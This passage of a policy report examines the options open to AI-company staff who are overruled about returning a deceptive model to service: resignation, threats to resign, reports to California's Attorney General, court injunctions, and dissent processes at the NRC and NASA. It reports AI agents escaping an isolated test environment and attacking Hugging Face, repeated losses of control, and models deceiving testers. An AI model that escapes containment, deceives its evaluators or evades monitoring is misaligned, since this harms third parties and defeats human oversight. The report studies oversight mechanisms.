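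Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said on CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) quotes him calling the pace of progress a warning sign "that we need to slow down". Altman and Elon Musk also said within days that development should slow. But Coxon had suggested that safety might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei wrote in an essay on the subject that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing".

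That is too harsh, because an admission by a chief executive gives legislators and staff something to hold him to. It is also unclear how much credit Coxon deserves, since OpenAI had announced its first pause three weeks before he resigned, and over a thousand employees of the leading companies had called for a slowdown in July.

### What legislators did

Coxon's warning drew a broader response from Congress than earlier statements by AI staff had, including from members who rarely debate AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Dozens of members called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who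 chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, said he was working with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks.

Some of this was already under way. Thune had said in July that he had been working on the legislation for quite a while, and paddo writes that Sanders was already drafting his bill. The House had only four more days of business before the November elections, and its Republican leaders showed no urgency about the matter. A senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Many other Democrats talked about addressing the issue in 2027 if their party won a majority in either house.

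New York's city council moved faster, holding a hearing on 5 October. Coxon told members that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. Former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also testified, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), and staff from four AI companies answered questions. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to come only after the council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that she could subpoena them.

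The council was considering a bill to give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after a report. Another bill would require outside validation of some AI systems before anyone deploys them in the city. If the second bill became law and covered returning models, an outside reviewer might be able to keep one out of use in New York, which no resignation has achieved. Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that Menin also invited current employees to come forward confidentially. An evaluator should check the law before accepting, because New York's whistleblower statute protects reports to local legislators, but California's SB 53 doesn't list them as protected recipients.

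### Departures over military contracts

Alex Turner, a research scientist, did dispute a specific decision, and tried harder to change it before leaving than anyone else on public record. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes a months-long campaign against a contract that would let the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models for any lawful purpose. Turner thought its terms would permit autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

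Turner first organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, which about 250 colleagues signed within a day or two. He persuaded Dean and others to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused similar terms. He then spent his holidays writing 25 pages of contract language and rules for a review body, and sent them to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis told him to have them evaluated by two senior policy staff, who passed him to junior colleagues and never gave him an assessment. News that Google had signed broke on 27 April 2026, and Turner left on 9 June.

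His work inside Google may have had some effect. The New York Times reported in March that Google employees' signatures on the brief had added to some officials' doubts about relying on the company. This may have delayed the contract, but his resignation is not known to have changed any of its terms.

Two other people left over similar contracts. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got", according to Futurism's *Open Season*. OpenAI replied that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, Michigan Public (2026) reported. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, told colleagues in a letter that Google's management had "lost its moral compass", according to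 TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*.

In September, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind over safety and the pace of development. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that Chughtai thought progress might be moving faster than alignment research, and that Engels expected advanced systems to be capable of serious harm within five years. Like Coxon, they objected to the direction of the whole industry.

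### Has a resignation ever stopped a model?

No resignation is known to have stopped or delayed a model's return to service, but hardly anyone has tried. None of the people discussed in this section resigned publicly while a company was deciding whether to return a particular model to service, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen if an evaluator did. A public resignation that named the model on the day of its return might embarrass the company into a delay. Companies rarely explain such delays in full, so a private resignation could have contributed to one without outsiders knowing.

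The publicly known delays had causes other than resignations. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after researchers who still worked there raised security concerns. Zico Kolter testified that the Safety and Security Committee had twice requested a delay. OpenAI's two pauses followed security incidents.

Resignations also work slowly. Even with the largest audience any AI researcher has ever had for a resignation, Coxon took four weeks to get from his first post to a city council hearing. A model returned to service can do harm in its first week. An evaluator may reasonably resign to push for a law that would help the next person, but she can't count on it to stop the model she opposes.

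### What it costs to leave

The financial cost of resigning varies. Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept his equity in OpenAI. Giving up the shares made him more credible, since he no longer stood to gain from a high valuation of Anthropic. Turner was unemployed when he published his account and had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. Leike moved straight to a competitor. Well-known researchers can usually find other work, but someone whose American visa depends on her employer may have only 60 days to do so.

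Resigning also ends the evaluator's access to the evidence. She would no longer see any reports that the returned model was deceiving people in ordinary use, and her 200 tests would soon be out of date. Resigning could also weaken her legal position. In California, a person who resigns can normally claim wrongful termination only if the employer made working conditions intolerable.

A resignation also leaves the company with one less person who will object next time. In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI who had worked on the long-term risks of advanced AI had left. Some may have left for ordinary reasons. But if the most worried people are the most likely to resign, those who remain will tend to be more comfortable with the company's decisions, and executives will meet less resistance to returning the next model to service.

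In his reply to Coxon, Hubinger told the public that his employer had no adequate plan, and he kept his job. His example suggests that an employee whose company tolerates public criticism can get some of the attention a resignation brings without losing her access. Speaking out won't be safe everywhere, though, and a general opinion about extinction reveals fewer secrets than a test result does.

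In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner rejects the idea that safety-minded staff should stay to steer the company. "What steering?" he asks, noting that senior people with public commitments against autonomous weapons had not secured a single binding term. This is a serious objection to staying out of habit, but Turner also acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an internal ethics review, so insiders can sometimes still change a decision.

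### The threat to leave

Staff may have more influence before they resign than after, because the company can still make concessions to keep them. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner argues that Google wouldn't have cared if a hundred ordinary engineers had quit, but that a few people it could hardly replace might have changed its mind. He thought Dean alone could have stopped the Pentagon contract by threatening to leave.

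As far as outsiders know, nobody tested that theory. Turner infers that Dean made no threat, because Turner would have expected one to produce at least some binding terms. Dean left Google in August 2026, after the contract was signed, and no public information connects his departure to the contract.

Two other episodes show that such pressure can work. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, after thousands of employees signed a petition and about a dozen resigned. In November 2023 employees' threat to move en masse to Microsoft helped bring Altman back to OpenAI. The second episode should also worry safety staff, because employees used their leverage to defeat a board that was trying to hold the chief executive to account.

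Turner prefers a small group because a large one is easy to break up. The company can offer its most valuable members a retention bonus, and once a few accept, the others doubt that leaving would achieve anything. But a small group works only if the company needs its members. An evaluator the company could replace in a month has little leverage alone. She would have more if the engineer who runs the model's monitoring and the head of her team were both prepared to leave with her.

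A staff member who threatens to resign would do best to do so privately before the model returns, while the executive can still change course without a public retreat, and to ask for something modest, such as a repeat of the tests by another team. She should threaten only to leave, never to release confidential material. She also has to mean it, because if the company refuses and she stays, the executive will have less reason to believe her the next time.

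## Can overruled staff reach a regulator that can act in time?

An overruled evaluator can tell the government what she knows, whether she stays or resigns. Her report could lead to an order that the chief executive has to obey. But no official in California can order a company to take a model out of service without first persuading a judge, and that includes the Attorney General. A company can return a model to service within days, while the Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026, about four months after the attack that prompted the suit.

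### Who reads a report to the Attorney General?

Suppose the evaluator calls California's whistleblower hotline the morning after the model returns. The Attorney General's office answers, but according to the Institute for Law & AI, it must by law refer calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. California has no agency that supervises AI models, so a complaint about a deceptive model may well stay with the Attorney General's own lawyers.

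Those lawyers know a lot about companies that mislead the public but may know much less about testing models. The Institute wrote in early 2026 that the office needed access to specialists who could evaluate AI risks. A lawyer can see that a company broke a published limit of 1%, but may not know whether 3 deceptions in 200 tests are alarming. The evaluator would have to explain that in her report and say which real tasks resemble her tests.

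At this stage the office's most useful power is the investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information that it can make before it sues anyone. An insider can make a subpoena much more effective because she knows which documents exist. If the state asks for "all safety records", the company's lawyers can argue for weeks about what that covers. They would have much less to argue about if the state asked for one written objection and the executive's reply. But such a precise request also helps the company guess who told the state about the document, and the hotline's confidentiality rules can't prevent that.

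California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has an extra reason to listen to OpenAI staff, because he negotiated the 2025 memorandum that lets the company's Safety and Security Committee halt a release. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report, quotes him saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". An evaluator who could show that leadership had hidden a failed test from the committee would be telling him that a safeguard he negotiated wasn't working. She should also check whether the same facts show a breach of SB 53, because breaking an agreement with the state is not necessarily breaking a law, and her protection may depend on whether a law was broken.

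### Why do incident reports go to another agency?

Under SB 53, companies report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), but employees take warnings of a catastrophe to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

The act doesn't explain the split, but legislators probably used what the state already had. OES deals with emergencies, so it was a natural place to send reports of them. The Attorney General already ran the whistleblower hotline and can take companies to court. Staff can still report a critical safety incident to OES, as any member of the public can, but OES must review only the reports that companies send and can choose whether to review the public's.

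Under this arrangement, each agency may see only part of a case. As the Institute points out, a company does not have to tell OES about a specific and substantial danger that has not yet become an incident, so reporting it is left to employees. In the invented example, OES might have the company's report on the deception that led it to withdraw the model, while the Attorney General might have the evaluator's warning about its return. The two agencies may share what they receive, and the Institute urges them to work closely together. The evaluator could make sharing more likely by mentioning the earlier incident in her report and suggesting that the Attorney General ask OES for the file.

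Even if OES had the whole file, it could do little about the model. The Institute found that OES lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. An evaluator who wants a model stopped therefore has little reason to prefer OES, although it is a sensible place to report a company for missing a reporting deadline.

### Is there a federal regulator?

The Institute found that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI. In 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The center's staff could understand the evaluator's results, but agreeing to testing doesn't commit a developer to withdrawing a model when the testers are worried.

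The Federal Trade Commission and the SEC can act against companies that deceive people, but neither has a general power to decide whether a retrained model is safe enough to use.

The European Commission has more direct authority. Its AI Office takes anonymous reports online and can evaluate a general-purpose model. The Commission can then ask the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission gained these enforcement powers only in August 2026, and they would probably not apply to a model that a company had returned to service only for its own staff in San Francisco.

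### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early test of SB 53 came from outside the companies. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework required special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, the company had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53.

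OpenAI said the group had misread the rule. In its view, a model needed the safeguards only if it combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had found no such autonomy when it tested GPT-5.3-Codex, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed. But the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

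The Midas Project replied that an older and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Agencies have good reasons for such silence, since an early announcement can damage a company that did nothing wrong. But the silence left the Midas Project unable to tell whether anyone was looking into its complaint. By then the model had been on the market for several days.

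As an outsider, the Midas Project could only compare published documents and argue about what a sentence meant. Someone who took part in the review could have provided evidence of whether OpenAI had always read the rule that way or had adopted the reading once it knew which safeguards were missing. The same dispute could easily arise over a returning model if the company decided that a retrained version no longer met the conditions that require a safeguard. An evaluator who expects this should keep a note of how her colleagues understood the rule before the decision.

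### From the Hugging Face attack to the lawsuit

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 after escaping from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). According to the state's complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

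Other states moved before California did. Pennsylvania's Attorney General announced that the office had joined 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). MLex (2026) describes a multistate demand, apparently the same one, that OpenAI halt the tests behind the attack until it could run them safely. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena on 24 August.

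The demand for a halt was the closest any of these officials came to what an overruled evaluator wants, and it came within about a month of the announcement. But OpenAI could lawfully have ignored it. When the company paused some of its training on 18 August, it did not attribute the pause to the states.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The next day, OpenAI ended its second pause and resumed training its most capable models. It was allowed to, because a subpoena requires a company to hand over information but does not stop it from using its models in the meantime.

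California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two old and broad areas of law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law deals with interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta's office said in its announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

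The state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about how closely it was watching them. According to the complaint, OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI stop these practices and remove the danger to the public. He also wants the company to return money it obtained improperly, surrender profits, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 lost-control incidents as a violation by both, the penalties would total only $400,000. Counting violations another way, such as by the number of people misled, could produce a far larger sum. Either way, an order to change how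 it tests models would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

### What the state says OpenAI withheld

OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. The state accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, quotes the allegation that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply". *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta repeated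 the accusation at a press conference.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the misbehaviour, had published technical and independent reports, and would keep working constructively with the Attorney General. Holtzclaw (2026) reports in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that the company had already promised in August to isolate its test environments further, tighten internet restrictions and increase monitoring of its models' reasoning.

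Pusateri has a point about the rest of the industry. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR told Congress many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on instructions in the models' prompts. But this doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. His claim of transparency is also hard to reconcile with disclosing 27 incidents out of more than 80. The others may have been trivial, but outsiders can't check that without the details the state is asking for.

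The dispute over the subpoenas suggests that a well-funded company can withhold information for weeks after a state attorney general has formally demanded it. But an overruled evaluator who has seen the incident files could tell the state in an afternoon what is missing from the company's answer.

It isn't clear whether any employee called the hotline. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI staff on a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress will lead to a catastrophic loss of control, but this shows only that the state's lawyers had read the staff's statements. The count of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI, and the complaint says that both the company and third parties have identified further attacks. If an employee did call, Bonta would have good reason not to mention it.

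An earlier report might have helped a great deal. According to Headwaters Wire, the state now alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. If the two employees who reportedly warned executives about monitoring before the attack had reasonable cause to believe this, they could have reported a breach of SB 53 to the Attorney General in the spring. OpenAI might have answered that the framework did not require such monitoring for models still in testing, but the state could still have started asking questions before the attack.

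### Does the Attorney General need a broken law?

The Institute for Law & AI wrote that the Attorney General has "no clear mandate to intervene in the absence of a legal violation". If that is right, the Attorney General may sympathize with an evaluator who reports a lawful but dangerous return to service, but will not intervene.

The lawsuit suggests that Bonta needs less to act than the Institute's wording might imply, though it doesn't contradict the Institute, since he does allege violations. The complaint's title page doesn't cite SB 53, and Xinhua reports only unfair competition and nuisance claims. The laws behind both claims long predate frontier models. If a court agrees that careless testing of dangerous models can be an unfair practice or a public nuisance, a future Attorney General could act on a danger that no AI law mentions.

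A breach of SB 53 could still support the claim, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices and Californian courts let the state use it to enforce other statutes. Bonta also has a practical reason to sue under the older law, which expressly provides for orders to stop a practice. Such an order could keep a model out of service. SB 53 allows much larger penalties, but its enforcement section does not mention these orders.

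There are good reasons not to expect much from this. Bonta sued after an attack with an identifiable victim, dozens of other incidents and months of public alarm. The evaluator has only a prediction and three deceptions observed in a test. A judge who accepts that an actual break-in was a public nuisance might well reject the same claim about a model that has harmed nobody since its return. OpenAI also has serious arguments, and the court has not yet ruled on any of this. If the court dismisses the nuisance claim, the Institute's warning will look stronger than it did before the suit.

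OpenAI's proposed amendments to SB 53 would give the state a more specific rule to enforce, but Fortune (2026) cites an expert who thought the request might also protect the company's lead by hindering competitors.

### How the timescales compare

Companies have restored models and resumed tests much faster than any government has acted.

| Event | Time taken | Measured from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restores the previous version of GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 24 hours | The start of the change |
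| OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations, July 2026 | 3 days | The day its agents crashed an internal server |
| OpenAI resumes training its most capable models, October 2026 | 11 days | The incident of 20 September |
| A developer reports a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The discovery of the incident |
| A large developer updates an employee who reported anonymously | Every month | The employee's report |
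| A large developer gives its directors a summary of reports | At least every quarter | The previous summary |
| Alabama subpoenas OpenAI | 34 days | OpenAI's announcement of 21 July |
| California subpoenas OpenAI | 71 days | The same announcement |
| California sues OpenAI | 118 days | The same announcement |

The legal deadlines in the table apply only to sending information. A company that reports an incident on the fifteenth day may have kept the model running until then, and can leave it running afterwards. The Institute does see a useful side effect in the 24-hour rule, which gives a company a reason to tell its staff quickly that it has reported an incident, so that they don't report it to the Attorney General unnecessarily.

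California lets employees go to the Attorney General first, or report inside and outside the company on the same day. If the evaluator used only the internal channel on the day of the model's return and waited for her first monthly update, the model would have been in service for a month before any official heard of it.

The 118 days are a poor estimate of how long her own case would take. Bonta's office was investigating an attack by hundreds of agents and a company that, according to the office, would not cooperate. Four months is quick for a lawsuit of that size. A case about one model, one published limit and one test result would need far less investigation, especially if the person who ran the test had already supplied the records. But the office would also have less reason to treat it as urgent.

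### Could a court hold a model back sooner?

A public nuisance case can take decades, so an evaluator could not wait for a final judgment. Santa Clara County sued the makers of lead paint in 2000, other California counties and cities joined the suit, and the parties settled in 2019.

A judge can issue temporary orders long before a trial. A temporary restraining order can come within days and lasts until the judge can hold a proper hearing. A preliminary injunction, which follows that hearing, can last until the trial. The Unfair Competition Law also applies to a company that "proposes to engage" in a forbidden practice, so in principle the Attorney General could go to court before a model returns to service. Boone and Xinhua mention no request for a temporary order against OpenAI.

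A California judge deciding on a preliminary injunction considers how likely the state is to win and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime. *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a decision of the state's supreme court, gives public bodies, including the state, an advantage when they sue under a law that provides for injunctions. If the public body shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, and the judge must then compare the two harms.

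Even a state with a clear statute on its side can fail to change a company's conduct within six months, as California's case against Uber and Lyft shows. The state and three of its cities sued the companies on 5 May 2020 for treating their drivers as contractors. They asked for a preliminary injunction in late June and won it about seven weeks later, on 10 August. An appeal court suspended the order before it took effect, then upheld it in October. Voters changed the law in November, and the companies never had to comply with the order.

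An order about a model could require much less than the one against Uber and Lyft, which would have had to reorganise their businesses. An AI company might only have to wait two weeks while an independent evaluator repeated 200 tests. Judges are more willing to order a short delay, and a company might agree to one to avoid a hearing at which the state would read out its test results. The Attorney General's lawyers could propose this by phone. That may be the quickest way they can realistically help the evaluator, though it depends on whether the company cares what a judge or the public would think.

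The strength of the state's case would depend on what the company has promised. If the framework allowed no more than 1% deception and the model scored 1.5%, the state could argue that returning the model to service was an unlawful practice and ask the judge to keep it out of service until it passed. This is the best scenario for the evaluator because the judge could compare the score with the limit without having to decide how dangerous the model was.

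If the company had falsely announced that it had fixed the deception, the state might win an order against it. The evaluator might still not get the model withdrawn, because the company could comply by correcting the announcement.

If the framework left the decision to an executive's judgement, the state would have to argue that the executive's reasoned decision was unfair or created a nuisance. It would probably need evidence of a serious and fairly immediate danger, such as a model that had switched off its monitors and was about to start work inside customers' networks. Few judges would overrule a company's safety review within a week because of three deceptions in a test, and they'd be right to hesitate if the state had no expert of its own.

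The evaluator could gain the most time by reporting as soon as she learns of the decision, before the model returns to service. Her legal protection may be less secure then, unless she is a covered employee and can describe a catastrophic danger. For anyone else, reporting this early could help the Attorney General most but also carry the most risk.

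## How do other industries handle overruled experts?

An evaluator who opposes a model's return to service wants someone to decide whether she is right about the model, but a judge will mostly consider whether the company broke a law. Some organisations that handle dangerous technology give their experts a formal right of dissent, which obliges management to examine an objection on its merits and answer it. Unlike a whistleblower, who usually alleges wrongdoing, the expert doesn't have to.

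*Stifling Dissent*, a review of dissent channels at six US agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that some channels only make leaders aware of a disagreement, while others try to settle it. The State Department's Dissent Channel, created during the Vietnam War, carries a diplomat's message to the Secretary of State's policy staff, who usually reply within 60 days but don't have to engage with the argument. Joseph Cassidy used it to challenge American political strategy in Iraq. Much later, he heard informally that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks". The channels at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and NASA try to settle the disagreement.

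### The nuclear regulator's process

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors. It created its Differing Professional Opinion programme in 1980, a year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. Under the directive that the NRC (2023) now follows, nearly all employees and contractors can challenge an established technical, legal or policy position connected with the agency's mission. A separate Non-Concurrence Process covers drafts, so an employee can object before a decision and again after it. A challenge to an established position goes through these steps:

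1. The employee files a written form. She describes the position she disputes, her own view, its importance for safety, what could happen if the agency rejects it, and the alternatives. She can also suggest reviewers.
2. The programme's manager screens the form, ideally within ten business days, and may bring her together with the decision-maker to look for a quick settlement.
3. If they don't settle, the agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one from her list if she provided one. Members should have no authority over her and, as far as possible, should not have helped to form the disputed position.
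4. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with her, examines records, interviews people and writes a report. Its target is 75 business days. Her motives and qualifications should play no part in the review.
5. The head of the office that issued the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision and sends it to her in writing with reasons. The panel's recommendations are not binding.
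6. She has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's senior career official, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. Their decision is final. Contractors can't appeal.

She can also ask the agency to publish the file, with or without her name, though management decides whether to do so.

Even if everyone meets the targets, a case that goes to appeal can take more than ten months. The directive tells managers to act "as appropriate" on an urgent safety matter, but it doesn't automatically suspend the disputed decision during the review.

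A dispute about the Palo Verde power station in Arizona shows why that matters. In December 2016 one of the two emergency diesel generators for the Unit 3 reactor exploded during a test. The plant's licence allowed the reactor to run for up to 10 days without one of them. NRC staff approved the owner's requests to extend this to 21 days and then to 62. Troy Pruett, a senior NRC official who oversaw the inspectors at reactors in that region, filed two differing opinions arguing that the approvals departed from the agency's regulations, procedures and practices.

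The panel agreed with much of his criticism, according to *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017), a critical account published by the Union of Concerned Scientists. The owner's risk assessment had assumed that all the other safety equipment would work perfectly. Under NRC guidance, staff weren't supposed to even review a request for more than 14 days, and they hadn't explained why they set the guidance aside. The agency had also cited that guidance when it refused a very similar request from another plant. Management had chosen three of the panel's four members, and a majority still supported the approvals, although many of the panel's 18 observations were critical.

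Officials can document a decision badly and still be right, so the panel's conclusion is less puzzling than Lochbaum found it. The bigger problem is that the panel reported in June 2017, months after the 62 days had run out, so Pruett could not have changed what happened at the reactor even if he had won. He did get a public list of weaknesses in the agency's reasoning, with recommendations for better guidance.

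### Do NRC staff use it?

NRC staff filed 28 differing opinions between 2004 and November 2014, and the agency decided 24 of them, according to the NRC (2014). The Project On Government Oversight found that staff filed a little over three a year from 2010 to 2018, at an agency with more than 3,000 employees. They used the Non-Concurrence Process almost five times as often, possibly because it is simpler and comes before management has committed to a position.

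It is much less clear how often a filing changes the result. The NRC's 2014 account gives the number of decisions but not how many favored the employee. The agency surveyed 12 people who had filed and still worked there. Seven of the nine who replied said the process had added value to the final decision, but that could mean anything from a reversal to a better explanation. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, reported broad agreement among interviewees that the NRC would keep these processes even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal answer. That is a good reason to keep them, but a formal answer alone would be little use to an evaluator who wants a model stopped.

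All nine people who replied in 2014 said management had heard their views, eight said they had been treated fairly, and six had received an award. Other staff were more wary. In a 2015 survey, about a third of employees thought that using either process would harm a career, and about half didn't know. These figures come from an internal study of reprisals in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). About 15% of employees were unwilling to use the processes, and 82% of those gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. But the share of employees who thought it safe to speak up at the agency rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015.

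In its reprisal study, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) blacked out the figures for people who had filed differing opinions. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, published the leaked page. It shows that 100% of respondents to a 2016 survey reported a negative consequence, though he acknowledges there may have been only one respondent. More useful evidence comes from the NRC's inspector general, whose office confirmed in 2010 that several people who filed non-concurrences had received lower performance scores in the next rating period, though it couldn't establish that the filing was the cause. Although the NRC forbids reprisals, rewards some dissenters and publishes unflattering surveys about itself, many of its staff still expect to suffer for using the process. An AI company would need to do more than write down a right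 to dissent before its staff trusted it.

Former NRC officials have also complained about the burden of handling differing opinions. At a June 2025 workshop described in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025), they recommended spending less effort on minor issues and finding more ways to settle cases without escalating them. Since staff file so few differing opinions, the burden must come mainly from how long each one takes. Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, when the target was 120.

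A formal filing can still be useful after the employee has been overruled. In September 2026, two senior members of Congress wrote to the NRC asking for every differing opinion and non-concurrence about its current overhaul of nuclear rules, together with management's responses (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They could ask for these documents because the agency has to keep them.

### Challenger and Columbia

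NASA's two shuttle disasters show what can happen when experts lose an argument and the people in charge never hear of it. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. They recommended launching only if the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest earlier flight.

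NASA managers challenged Thiokol's recommendation not to launch Challenger. Thiokol's managers then met privately, and one executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed the recommendation over the engineers' objections. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by William Rogers, found that the officials who approved the launch did not know about the engineers' original recommendation or their continued opposition. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer.

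In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers tried three times to get images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the requests. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email warning of potentially grave hazards but never sent it. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts aboard.

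The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe, rather than requiring someone to show that it was safe. The engineers couldn't show that it was unsafe without the images.

An executive could put the evaluator in the same position by asking her to prove that deception in 3 of 200 tests will cause harm in ordinary work. She may need evidence that she can get only after the model returns to service. The company withdrew the model because it was deceptive, so it would be more sensible to ask the people who want it back to show that they have fixed the problem or that the safeguards will contain it.

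### NASA's formal dissent process

After Challenger, NASA set up a limited system for reporting safety concerns. After Columbia, it added a process for resolving dissent and created "technical authorities", which NASA (2013) traces to the Columbia board's report. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes these as specialists in engineering, safety and health who oversee projects independently of the managers running them. The board had wanted an engineering authority funded directly by headquarters and not responsible for a programme's schedule or cost.

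NASA's technical authorities have more power than an NRC panel. Under rules from about 2008 in the agency's *Waiver FAQs*, project managers had to follow a technical authority's directions about the requirements that authority set, but they could ask for a review at a higher level.

Other staff can file a Formal Dissent, as NASA has called it since 2020. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) describes this as a substantive disagreement with a decision that the dissenter thinks is against NASA's best interests and important enough for higher management to review promptly. The dissent can go as high as the Administrator, who heads the agency.

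NASA has tried to keep minor disagreements out of its dissent process. *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older set of NASA training slides, requires the dissenter to have a sound rationale, to judge the matter important enough for higher management, and to ask for a recorded decision. It excludes remarks such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it."

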